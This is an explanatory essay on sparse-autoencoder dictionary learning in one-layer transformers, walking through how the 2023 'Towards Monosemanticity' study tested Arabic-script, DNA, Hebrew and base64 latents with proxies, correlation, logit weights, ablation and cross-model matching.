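# Arabic-script, DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents in one-layer transformer dictionaries

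## Neurons, superposition and sparse dictionaries before October 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined four units they had extracted from a very small language model at the AI company Anthropic. One seems to detect Arabic script, one DNA sequences, one Hebrew script, and one base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data with 64 printable characters. Such a unit could show that the model itself tracks Arabic or DNA, or only that its training text contains them and a good sorting method will find them.

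### Tokens, logits and split characters

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be common words, fragments such as "ing", or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for coming next. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7, while adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

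Non-Latin text adds a complication for two of the four units, those for Arabic and Hebrew script. Computers store text as bytes, and the usual standard, UTF-8, uses one to four bytes per character. The Arabic letter ث is number U+062B in the Unicode catalogue of characters, or 11000 101011 in binary. UTF-8 puts the first five digits in one byte and the last six in another, each after a fixed marker (110 and 10), giving d8 and ab in hexadecimal. The tokenizer in the 2023 experiments has whole tokens for only the most common non-Latin characters, so it splits this letter into two tokens, `\xd8` followed by `\xab`.

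The first half roughly indicates the script. `\xd8` and `\xd9` often open a letter from the basic Arabic block, and `\xd7` opens most letters from the basic Hebrew block. A token can also be longer than a byte. For example, the Tamil letter ண (U+0BA3) becomes `\xe0\xae` and then `\xa3`. To produce Arabic or Hebrew, a model therefore has to do two rather different things: predict that another letter of the script will begin, and complete a letter already begun. A unit may be active on only one half of a letter, in which case a token-by-token count will record the other half as a miss.

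### Neurons and superposition

The model is a single-layer transformer. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. For each token, the model keeps a list of 128 numbers called the residual stream. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens to that list. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then multiplies the 128 numbers by a matrix to get 512, replaces the negative ones with zero (ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get 128 numbers, which it adds to the stream. Finally, layer norm rescales the stream, and another matrix converts it into logits.

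Each of the 512 positions in the middle is a neuron, and the number there is its activation on the current token. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why neurons are a natural place to look for meaning. In the residual stream, one could rotate all the vectors, rotate the neighbouring matrices back, and have the same model, so no single coordinate there has a special status. ReLU breaks that symmetry by acting on each neuron separately, so individual neurons might be meaningful, though this isn't guaranteed.

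Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their own model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The classic example from image recognition is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron is active, an observer learns that one of several things is present but has to look elsewhere to find out which.

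Superposition is the leading hypothesis for why polysemanticity occurs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in small networks with artificial data, where they knew in advance which properties (here called "features") the network had to represent. They found that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, if the features are sparse, meaning seldom present.

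For example, two dimensions can represent three sparse features. Three arrows of length 1, drawn in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, each represent one feature. If only the first feature is present, the point sits at the tip of the first arrow. Measuring how far the point lies along each arrow gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the two negative values into zeros, so the network recovers exactly which feature is present from two numbers. If two features are present at once, each measures 0.5 instead of 1 and the scheme loses information, but this seldom happens when features are sparse. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to each other but many more that are nearly at right angles, so a layer of 512 neurons could in principle represent thousands of rare features with little confusion. Each feature would then be a direction across many neurons, and each neuron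 would take part in many features, so it would appear polysemantic.

If this is right, neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. Most of the work that follows assumed so, though not everyone still does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the learned units meant to replace them.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

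The quickest way to guess what a neuron detects is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages that activate the neuron most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be badly misleading. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and the paper treated each number as a neuron. In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were all questions about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date, and in a collection of novels they described people taking things from pockets, coats and briefcases.

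To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, 82% of those that came from arbitrary directions in the 768-dimensional space, and 14% of those drawn at random. Finding a pattern among a unit's top examples is therefore almost no evidence that the unit is special. The patterns also changed with the text, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

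The paper traces the effect to three causes. The datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's space, so the extremes along any direction come from a different region for each dataset. Sentences near each other in that space resemble each other, so the sentences at any extreme will look coherent. People also see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

Some directions do keep their meaning from one kind of text to another, though the top ten sentences are a poor way to identify them. The paper also sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, but a random ordering would almost never pass four times.

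### A base64 neuron in 2022

One possible remedy for superposition is to build a model that avoids it. Elhage and colleagues tried this in June 2022 with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). It multiplies each number in a layer by its share in a softmax over the whole layer (the same exponentiate-and-divide step that turns logits into probabilities), so large values suppress small ones. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1), with activity spread over four neurons, shrinks to a quarter in each. The function therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron.

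In a one-layer SoLU model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appears to fire precisely on base64 text. Because the model has only one layer, the neuron's output goes more or less directly to the logits, so they could also use two matrix multiplications to see which next tokens it favours. It raises the logits of mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words and lowers those of common English tokens. This effect matches the text that activates the neuron, and because the two findings come from different parts of the network, together they are better evidence than a list of top examples. The 2023 study uses the same double check. Elhage and colleagues did not count how often this neuron fires on text that isn't base64.

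To measure success over the models as a whole, evaluators looked at the text on which a neuron fired most strongly and judged, after a minute or two, whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

The first problem was that SoLU alone made models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance with an extra normalization step that rescales small vectors, but they came to think that this step lets superposition back in through the small activations. The second problem was a new form of the one Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out. In a note added to the paper later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had grown pessimistic about their measure, because top examples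 show only whether a neuron responds to one thing when it is strongly active. A function designed to clean up large activations will do well on such a test whatever happens to the small ones.

By 2023 the Anthropic group had given up on the approach for a deeper reason, that neurons stayed polysemantic even when superposition was impossible. Bricken and colleagues found this by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain it with a calculation in which four kinds of context, A to D, occur equally often, each has its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so lower is better.

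- If the neuron fires on A alone, the model is certain in a quarter of cases and must guess among three tokens in the rest. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82.
- If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.

Even without superposition, training a language model to predict the next token favors neurons that cover several things vaguely over neurons that cover one thing well. That left the option of training the model normally and looking for better units afterwards.

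### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning describes each vector in a set as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Researchers had applied it to word embeddings for years before 2023, and a group around Zeyu Yun applied it to a 12-layer transformer in 2021. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had also trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer, in an interim report that Bricken and colleagues credit for focusing on the method early.

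A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input. Here the input **x** is the list of 512 neuron activations on one token. The version in the 2023 study consists of an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

```
encoder:   f     = ReLU( W_e (x − b_d) + b_e )
decoder:   x_hat = W_d f + b_d
loss:      L     = average over all x of  ( ‖x − x_hat‖²  +  λ ‖f‖₁ )
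```

The vector **f** holds the activations of the autoencoder's hidden units, which together form the dictionary. ReLU keeps these activations at or above zero. The matrix W_e determines which inputs activate each unit, and the vector b_e holds a threshold for each unit. The encoder first subtracts a fixed vector, b_d, from the input. Each column of W_d is a direction in the space of the 512 neurons. The decoder reconstructs the input as x_hat by multiplying each direction by its unit's activation, summing the results and adding b_d back.

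The first term of the loss is the squared error between the real and reconstructed activations, averaged over the 512 neurons. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of **f**, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more units than neurons could copy its input by spreading it across all its units. Because active units increase the penalty, most units stay at zero on most tokens. The columns of W_d have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller.

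The penalty can favour one unit for a combination of properties over a separate unit for each, an effect that comes up again when dictionaries grow. Suppose two properties often occur together, with directions at right angles and activations of 3 and 4. Two separate units give a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7, while one unit that points along the combination reproduces the same vector with an activation of 5. Where the dictionary has room, the loss therefore favours the combined unit, even if the model itself uses the two general ones.

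Bricken and colleagues call the autoencoder's hidden units "features", the same word they use for whatever the model represents. Because the two may not coincide, the neutral name for a hidden unit is a "latent". Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they read some of their results as favouring the first view.

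The encoder has to infer thousands of activations from 512 numbers. Infinitely many answers fit, and only the assumption that nearly all the activations are zero narrows the choice. Finding the best sparse answer exactly is hard in general, and stronger methods exist than the encoder's single matrix followed by ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker method partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover structure that is present in the activations but that the model itself could not access. An encoder built much like an MLP layer should be about as capable as the model's own machinery. This is a sensible precaution that makes artefacts less likely, though it doesn't rule them out.

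### The apostrophe latent

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* the month before the Anthropic study appeared. They applied the same idea to larger models, the open-source Pythia family. They worked mainly on the residual stream and used one matrix for both encoder and decoder, whereas Bricken and colleagues used separate matrices. Their best-known example is latent 556, which responds to apostrophes.

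It is a useful precedent because of how they displayed it. They took every token on which the latent was active, grouped the tokens by activation strength, and counted which tokens fell into each range. Most are apostrophes, which dominate the higher ranges, but other punctuation marks appear in the lower ones. The main text slightly overstates this by describing the latent as active only on apostrophes. For comparison, they made the same count for the single coordinate of the residual stream that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes are also a large fraction of its top range, but they account for very little of the middle and lower ranges. Anyone who had read only the top examples might have taken both the latent and the coordinate for apostrophe detectors.

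When Cunningham and colleagues removed the latent's contribution, the logit for "s" fell the most, as expected if the latent helps the model write possessives and words like "let's". But the latent doesn't respond to all apostrophes. A second latent covers endings like "I'll" and "they'll", and a third covers "don't" and "won't". So a month before the Arabic and base64 cases, there was already an example of a latent that fired almost only on apostrophes but missed some that other latents covered.

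That paper also reports that the method often failed in MLP layers, where many latents never became active, sometimes leaving fewer live latents than neurons. As the weight of the sparsity penalty changed, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a best setting. The paper presents this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but adds that confirming it would need many more experiments.

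### The models and runs of the 2023 study

Bricken and colleagues studied the MLP layer, where Cunningham's group had run into trouble, in the simplest model that has one. They trained two transformers, A and B, that differ only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. Each has one layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers, and 512 ReLU neurons, and was trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

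The training data for the autoencoders came from running 40 million passages from the Pile through a model and keeping the neuron activations on 250 tokens from each, which gave 10 billion vectors. Training used a little over 8 billion of these, each once, in a million steps of 8,192 vectors. At four points early in training, latents that had stopped firing were reset to point at inputs that the autoencoder was reproducing badly. Dictionary sizes ranged from 512 latents, equal to the number of neurons, to 131,072.

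| Run | Transformer | Latents | Latents per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/0 | A | 512 | 1 |
| A/1 | A | 4,096 | 8 |
| A/2 | A | 16,384 | 32 |
| A/5 | A | 131,072 | 256 |
| B/1 | B | 4,096 | 8 |

Runs A/0 to A/5 use the same sparsity penalty but differ in dictionary size, so a reader can follow one latent as the dictionary grows and see it split into several narrower ones. B/1 has the same settings as A/1 but was trained on the other transformer's activations, on different tokens, to check whether a latent also appears in a second model.

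*Towards Monosemanticity* used a one-layer model because it probably has fewer features to find, training it for far longer than usual takes little compute, and a latent's effect on the logits is nearly linear, so it can be read from the weights. The paper notes that this last advantage has a drawback. When a model's only layer feeds straight into the logits, features are more likely to be simple directions, and findings are less likely to carry over to deeper models.

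They also had no reliable metric for the quality of a dictionary. They tried one based on information theory, but it did not track how interpretable the latents looked. Instead they relied on a combination of reconstruction error, how many latents were alive and how often they fired, toy models with known answers, and their own judgement of whether the latents made sense. A base64 latent appeared so reliably that they came to treat its presence as a sign that a run had worked. They had therefore already selected to some extent for legible latents, and for a base64 latent in particular, before the detailed tests began, and they say openly that they then picked the four cases because these were easy to analyse.

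All four latents come from run A/1, and each latent's name is its run followed by its own number. The Arabic-script latent is A/1/3450, the DNA latent is A/1/2937, the Hebrew latent is A/1/416 and the base64 latent is A/1/2357. Names such as A/neurons/489 refer to the transformer's neurons.

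## How the 2023 study tested a single latent

For each of the four latents, Bricken and colleagues try to establish five claims:

1. When the latent is active, the context (Arabic script, for example) is usually present. They call this specificity.
2. When the context is present, the latent is usually active. They call this sensitivity.
3. The latent changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the context.
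4. The latent does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. A similar latent appears when they apply dictionary learning to a different model.

Elsewhere in machine learning, specificity and sensitivity in these senses are usually called precision and recall. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, defines precision as the fraction of positive calls that are correct, and recall as the fraction of real cases that a detector catches. In medicine, "specificity" means the fraction of healthy people who test negative, and almost any latent would score well by that measure. Arabic script accounts for about 0.13% of tokens in the training text. A unit that fired at random on 1% of tokens would be inactive on 99% of the non-Arabic ones, but only 0.13% of its activations would fall on Arabic.

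Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on specificity, because a latent that fires only in one rare context isn't polysemantic in the usual sense, even if it misses much of that context. But high specificity doesn't show that the researchers have described the context correctly. Persian is written in Arabic script, so a latent that responded only to Persian would be perfectly specific to Arabic script, and only its low sensitivity would show that this description was too broad.

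### Four contexts with distinctive characters

*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, gives CCTGGTACTGTACG as an example of DNA and the last eleven characters of a YouTube address, such as dQw4w9WgXcQ, as an example of base64. Each of the four contexts has a distinctive set of characters, so a short program can check whether text belongs to it. A program to recognize text about fantasy games, the study's example of a context that is difficult to score, would be much harder to write.

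Bricken and colleagues "cherry-picked" the four latents for ease of analysis, and within each context they mainly studied the most active latent. They offer the four cases as an existence proof, and it is legitimate to pick the clearest cases for that purpose. But we can't tell from them how many of the other 4,092 latents in the dictionary would do as well. Contexts with their own characters may also be unusually easy for the model and the autoencoder, since a single token is often enough to recognise them.

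### The proxy for DNA and base64

To measure specificity and sensitivity, the researchers need to know which tokens belong to a context without consulting the latent. Labelling tens of millions of tokens by hand is out of the question, so they compute a score, which they call a proxy:

```
score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )
```

Here *s* is a string of one or more tokens. P(s | context) is its probability in a given kind of text, such as DNA, and P(s) is its probability in the data overall. A score above zero means that the string is more likely in that context than in the data overall. Bricken and colleagues used a logarithm on the intuition that latents tend to track log-likelihoods, since they affect the logits roughly linearly.

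The 2023 study estimates P(s), the probability of a string s, by multiplying the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. This unigram estimate treats each token as independent of its neighbours, so it underestimates the probability of stock phrases, whose tokens often occur together.

To calculate P(s | context), the 2023 study treats DNA as a random string in which A, T, C and G each have a probability of 1/4. For base64, each of the 64 characters (the 26 letters in both cases, the ten digits, + and /) has a probability of 1/64, and any other character has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Using 10⁻¹⁰ instead of zero keeps the logarithm finite, but one stray character still lowers the score by about 23 points.

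A latent's activation on a token may partly depend on the tokens before it, so the researchers score strings of various lengths that end at that token and keep the highest score.

The examples below use natural logarithms and invented token frequencies: one in a million for AGT and GCC (with or without a space in front), one in 100,000 for CAT and 7f, and 3% for the comma. They also use the 10⁻¹⁰ floor for DNA, which is an assumption because the study gives that floor only for base64.

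| Tokens | Context | P(s) in the context | P(s) in all text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGT + GCC | DNA | 4⁻⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 19.3 |
| CAT | DNA | 4⁻³ ≈ 0.016 | 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 |
| comma + CAT | DNA | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | −12.2 |
| AGT + (space)GCC | DNA | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² | −3.7 |
| 7f | base64 | 64⁻² ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 |

AGT followed by GCC is far more likely in DNA than in ordinary text. CAT alone also gets a high score, even though it can also refer to an animal, because its probability is one in 64 in DNA and one in 100,000 in ordinary text. To avoid such false positives, the researchers always score at least two tokens together when looking for DNA. A comma followed by CAT scores far below zero.

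A space in the last token makes the score for AGT and GCC negative. Every string that ends at the current token contains that whole token, so choosing a different string can't remove the space. A longer run of clean DNA before it can outweigh the penalty. With these frequencies, each clean token adds about 9.7 points, so a second one in front would raise the score to 5.9. But in DNA printed as spaced triplets, every token has a space and lowers the score by about 13.4, so the proxy misses the sequence however long it is.

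The proxy can also be too broad. The string 7f gets a positive score for base64, but it could just as well be hexadecimal, a notation that uses only the digits and the letters A to F. The formula compares base64 with text in general, not with other kinds of code. It also penalises the equals signs that pad the end of many base64 strings. When a latent and its proxy disagree, either may be wrong, and someone has to read the passages to find out which.

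### The proxy for Arabic and Hebrew script

A random-character model would be a poor description of a written language, so for scripts the researchers start from the opposite probability, that of a given string being Arabic. Bayes' rule relates the two:

```
P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic)

score(s) = log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )
```

P(s) cancels, so the token frequencies no longer matter. The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string belongs to a Unicode block for Arabic script, such as U+0600 to U+06FF, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character doesn't. They estimate P(Arabic) by applying the same rule to a random sample of the data. With a value of 0.13%, complete characters can produce only two scores:

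```
all characters Arabic:       ln( 1 / 0.0013 )      ≈   6.6
any character not Arabic:    ln( 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.0013 )  ≈ −16.4
```

A single Arabic letter scores as high as a whole page of Arabic. Adding earlier tokens to a string of complete characters cannot raise the score, so taking the maximum over strings makes no difference here. Although the score is written as a likelihood ratio, it is almost a yes-or-no test of the characters in the current token. Spaces and full stops fail this test even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, because other scripts use them too.

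The researchers use a separate rule for characters split across tokens. If a string is a single token that holds only part of a character, they sample places where that token occurs and count how often it belongs to the script. For example, the token `\xa8` can be the second half of the Arabic letter ب or of the Hebrew letter ר. If 1% of its occurrences were Arabic (an invented figure), its score would be ln(0.01 / 0.0013), or about 2. If the researchers apply the rule exactly as they describe it, the token would then count as Arabic even in a Hebrew word, because the proxy uses the maximum score, which is the token's 2 rather than the complete letter's −16.4.

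The script proxy depends almost entirely on the current token, so a unit that responded to Arabic tokens regardless of context would match it very well. A match with this proxy therefore can't show that the model uses the surrounding words to identify the kind of text it is processing.

### Specificity at every level of activation

The researchers measure specificity by collecting the tokens on which a latent is active and plotting a histogram of their activations, with bars coloured by proxy score. They also show random examples from several activation levels so that readers can check the proxy scores. The whole range matters because a single percentage can hide large differences between activation levels. For the Arabic-script latent, the share of tokens in Arabic script rises from a quarter among the weakest activations to nearly all among the strongest.

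Bricken lists three possible reasons for weak activations outside the context:

- The proxy may be wrong, as it is for punctuation between Arabic words.
- The model may be unsure. If activation tracks the model's confidence, weak activations ought to be wrong some of the time, especially in a one-layer model that has to deal with split characters.
- The autoencoder may have too few latents. Features without a latent of their own could then appear as faint activations of many other latents.

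Reading the examples can expose errors in the proxy, but neither the examples nor the histogram can distinguish uncertainty in the model from an artefact of using too small an autoencoder.

Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already met the problem of weak activations in image recognition, when they studied neuron 3b:379 of the vision network InceptionV1 for *Curve Detectors*. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, but were too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation level occurred. The researchers therefore multiplied each level's frequency by its size to estimate its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

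Bricken and colleagues draw the same activation-weighted plot for the Arabic-script latent. Weighting by activation can substantially change the measured share of Arabic tokens. For example, a hypothetical latent might have an activation of 0.5 on 90 tokens, 27 of them Arabic, and an activation of 6 on ten more, all Arabic. Arabic tokens would make up 37% of the total by simple count, but their activation-weighted share would be (27 × 0.5 + 10 × 6) / (90 × 0.5 + 10 × 6), or 70%.

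Weighting makes sense in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the logits is nearly proportional to its activation. But it also discounts what the latent does when it is weakly active, which may be most of the time. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about a later Anthropic study, makes this complaint about a latent named after the Golden Gate Bridge, estimating by eye from a graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations.

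A clean histogram also can't show which property of the text a latent responds to when several properties occur together. Many of the images that most strongly activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so it could have been mistaken for a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues traced which parts of each image activated the neuron, then tested it on curves and angles they had drawn. The four language cases rely on existing passages from the training data, where such properties are harder to separate. The DNA latent, for example, could be tested on made-up runs of other capital letters.

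### Correlation with the proxy

Specificity can be measured from the tokens on which a latent is active, but measuring sensitivity also requires knowing the tokens on which it should have been active, which are hard to identify for most latents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, have a language model write new text that resembles a latent's activating examples, then measure how reliably the latent fires on it. This workaround is unnecessary for the four latents in the 2023 study, because the proxy identifies the context independently of the latent.

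Bricken and colleagues summarise specificity and sensitivity in a single number, the Pearson correlation between a latent's activation and its proxy. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. For the Arabic-script latent, they computed it over 40 million tokens after converting the proxy to a yes if its score was above zero and a no otherwise.

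The number is easiest to understand if the latent, too, is simply on or off. Crall proves that as the number of cases in which both variables are off grows without limit, their correlation approaches a simple formula, which ecologists already knew from studying which species occur together:

```
correlation  ≈  √( specificity × sensitivity )
```

The limit is a good approximation for rare contexts. If 1,300 of a million tokens are Arabic and a latent fires on 1,300 tokens, 1,040 of them Arabic, its specificity and sensitivity are both 80%. The exact correlation is then 0.7997, compared with 0.8 in the limit.

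Very different latents can have the same correlation. A value of 0.5 could mean that specificity and sensitivity are both 50%. It could also mean that the latent fires only in the context but misses three quarters of it, or that it fires throughout the context but three quarters of its activations fall outside it. This difference is crucial for judging whether a latent is polysemantic.

A real latent's activation varies between the tokens it fires on, which lowers the correlation further. When a context is rare, the correlation for a latent that fires on all of its tokens and nothing else is close to the latent's mean activation on those tokens divided by the square root of its mean squared activation. If such a latent for Arabic had an activation of 1 on half of the Arabic tokens and 9 on the rest, the correlation would be about 5/√41, or 0.78. A modest correlation may therefore reflect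 false or missed activations, uneven activation or errors in the proxy, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Logit weights

In principle, a latent could match a pattern in the text without having any importance for the model. But training the autoencoder makes no use of the weights that turn neuron activations into predictions, so those weights provide a separate check, as they did for the base64 neuron of 2022. To read a latent's effect from them, the researchers multiply its direction by the matrices that follow:

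```
logit weights of latent i  =  d_i · W_down · π · L · W_unembed
```

- d_i is the latent's direction, the 512 numbers in its column of the decoder.
- W_down is the second matrix of the MLP, which turns 512 numbers into 128.
- π subtracts the mean of those 128 numbers, and L multiplies each of them by a fixed factor. Together they approximate the layer norm.
- W_unembed turns the 128 numbers into one for each token in the vocabulary.

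Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the researchers shift the logit weights to make their median zero. They leave out tokens that hardly ever occur. If a latent had an activation of 5 and a logit weight of 0.4 for some token, it would add about 2 to that token's logit and multiply its odds against a token of zero weight by about 7.4. A real Arabic-script latent should have clearly positive weights, well apart from the mass around zero, for a small group of tokens that continue Arabic text.

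Bricken and colleagues point out three ways in which logit weights could exaggerate the importance of a latent:

- The weights may be so small that they make no appreciable difference even after multiplication by the activation.
- The latent may be active only where other parts of the model make the favoured tokens extremely unlikely. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in 100 million raises it to about seven in 100 million.
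- The approximation to the layer norm may be poor. The real layer norm divides by a quantity that depends on the whole residual stream and changes from token to token, whereas L stays the same.

All three depend on what happens in actual text, so the researchers also intervene in the running model.

### Ablation and pinning

For an ablation, they run a passage through the model up to the MLP and use the autoencoder to compute the latent's activation on each token. They then subtract the latent's contribution from the neurons and run the rest of the model:

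```
x_new = x − f_i(x) · d_i
```

The 2023 study subtracts the latent's contribution from the neuron activations at every token of the passage and records how the log-probability of each actual token changes. Subtraction is cleaner than replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction because it leaves in place whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce, so any change comes from removing the one latent.

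If the latent is active on token B in the sequence A, B, C, ablating it there changes the prediction of C. The ablation can't affect later predictions, because only attention moves information between tokens, and in a one-layer model attention comes before the MLP. Each change in a prediction therefore comes from a single activation.

An ablation addresses all three worries about logit weights, at least for the passages tested, because it uses the latent's real activations, includes the competing influences of the rest of the model, and applies the exact layer norm. If removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic letters, the latent's direction was helping it predict them.

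This doesn't show that the model stores the information only in that direction. Arabic text activates many neurons at once, and removing any direction that overlaps with their joint pattern would probably make the model's predictions somewhat worse. An ablation can also understate a latent's importance if other latents with similar directions still make the same tokens more likely. Finally, the subtraction may give some neurons negative activations, which ReLU prevents in normal operation.

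Pinning activates the latent where it doesn't belong. The researchers prompt the model with the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, because even such a weak model should continue them predictably. They then fix the latent at the highest activation they have observed and have the model generate text. When they pin the Arabic-script latent, the output changes to Arabic script.

Pinning is the most vivid of the tests, but it adds less evidence beyond the logit weights than it seems to. A latent's effect on the logits is almost linear in this model, so a large enough multiple of any direction that favours Arabic tokens should produce Arabic. Such a direction could presumably be built from the output weights alone, and it would pass the test even if the model never used it. Pinning shows that the latent's weights are large enough for it to overcome the rest of the model when it is at full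 strength. Ablation is better evidence about how the model normally works, because it involves ordinary activations on ordinary text.

### The search for a matching neuron

To rule out that the autoencoder had rediscovered a neuron already specific to Arabic script, the researchers searched for the script in the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron. They also examined the latent's direction, a vector of length 1 with one coefficient for each of the 512 neurons. A copy of a neuron would have one coefficient close to 1 and the rest near zero, while a direction spread evenly over all the neurons would have coefficients of about 0.04 in size.

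A latent whose direction is spread across many neurons might still correspond to a single neuron, with the others mainly cancelling the unwanted part of that neuron's activity. The researchers therefore compared the latent's activations with those of each neuron over about 40 million examples. They then examined the most correlated neuron's histogram and logit weights in the same way as the latent's. In earlier experiments, this search had occasionally found a similar neuron that they missed when they looked for the largest coefficient, perhaps because neurons differ in the scale of their activations.

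None of the four latents closely matches any neuron, so someone studying this model one neuron at a time would have missed all four. This is good evidence that dictionary learning can find things that studying individual neurons does not reveal.

The comparison with single neurons is much weaker evidence that the latents are the right directions. If the model spreads features over many neurons, a single neuron is easy to outperform. The four case studies don't include more demanding comparisons, such as a linear probe (a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction best separates Arabic from everything else) or the difference between the average neuron activations on Arabic tokens and on all others. They also don't include arbitrary directions, which would be useful for comparison because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in them as often as in neurons.

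A probe might well detect Arabic better than the latent does, because it would be trained only for that. This wouldn't count against the autoencoder as a tool for discovery, since the autoencoder was trained without labels. But if several quite different directions passed the tests for specificity and downstream effect equally well, passing them would be weak evidence that the model uses the latent's direction as a unit.

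### Matching latents across two models

To test the fifth claim, the researchers use run B/1, the dictionary of the same size trained on the second transformer. They record its latents' activations on 40,960,000 tokens and look for the one that correlates best with the latent from A/1. All four latents from A/1 have a counterpart, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92.

The researchers also compare the logit weights of each pair. These correlate less well, because most tokens have small weights that seem to vary randomly between the models. Bricken and colleagues regard this variation as interference from superposition and pay more attention to whether the same tokens stand out in both models. As a further check on the whole dictionary, they multiply a latent's activation on each token by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. Latents with similar activations also tend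 to be similar by this measure, so the researchers treat the correlation of activations as an adequate test.

A match makes it unlikely that a latent is an accident of one model's starting weights or of one autoencoder run. But the two transformers share an architecture and a training text, and Bricken and colleagues call this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". The two autoencoders also share a training method, along with any bias it has. If the L1 penalty leads one of them to merge two properties that often occur together, it will probably do the same to the other, and the merged latents will match. A strong enough pattern in the text could also affect the neuron activations of both models and produce a latent in each, even if neither model treats that pattern as a unit.

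## The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues examine A/1/3450 in more detail than the other three latents and use it to introduce their tests. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. A token that activates it is therefore about 620 times as likely to be in Arabic script as a random token.

Only 25% of the latent's weakest activations fall on Arabic script, compared with 98% of those above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but the rest of the weakest activations fall on something else, or at least on something the proxy doesn't count as Arabic.

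### Weak activations

All three of Bricken's explanations for weak activations (errors in the proxy, uncertainty in the model, and too few latents in the autoencoder) are plausible for this latent.

Two of the printed examples show errors in the proxy. In one, the latent fires on a newline, and in the other it fires on every token of a short Arabic passage, including a full stop. The proxy counts neither character as Arabic. These activations also show that the latent does more than detect individual Arabic tokens. A full stop is the same token in Arabic as in English, so the latent can respond to it selectively only if attention has brought in information from earlier in the passage.

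If the uncertainty is in the model itself, the latent is working correctly when it is right a quarter of the time at very weak activations and 98% of the time at strong ones. If the autoencoder has too few latents, the name "Arabic-script latent" would be wrong for much of the weak range. Under the other two explanations, the name would still be a fair description.

When Bricken and colleagues weight each activation by its size, most of the total comes from Arabic script, so the false activations have little effect on the model's predictions. This result doesn't help to choose between the three explanations, because they all predict weak activations outside Arabic.

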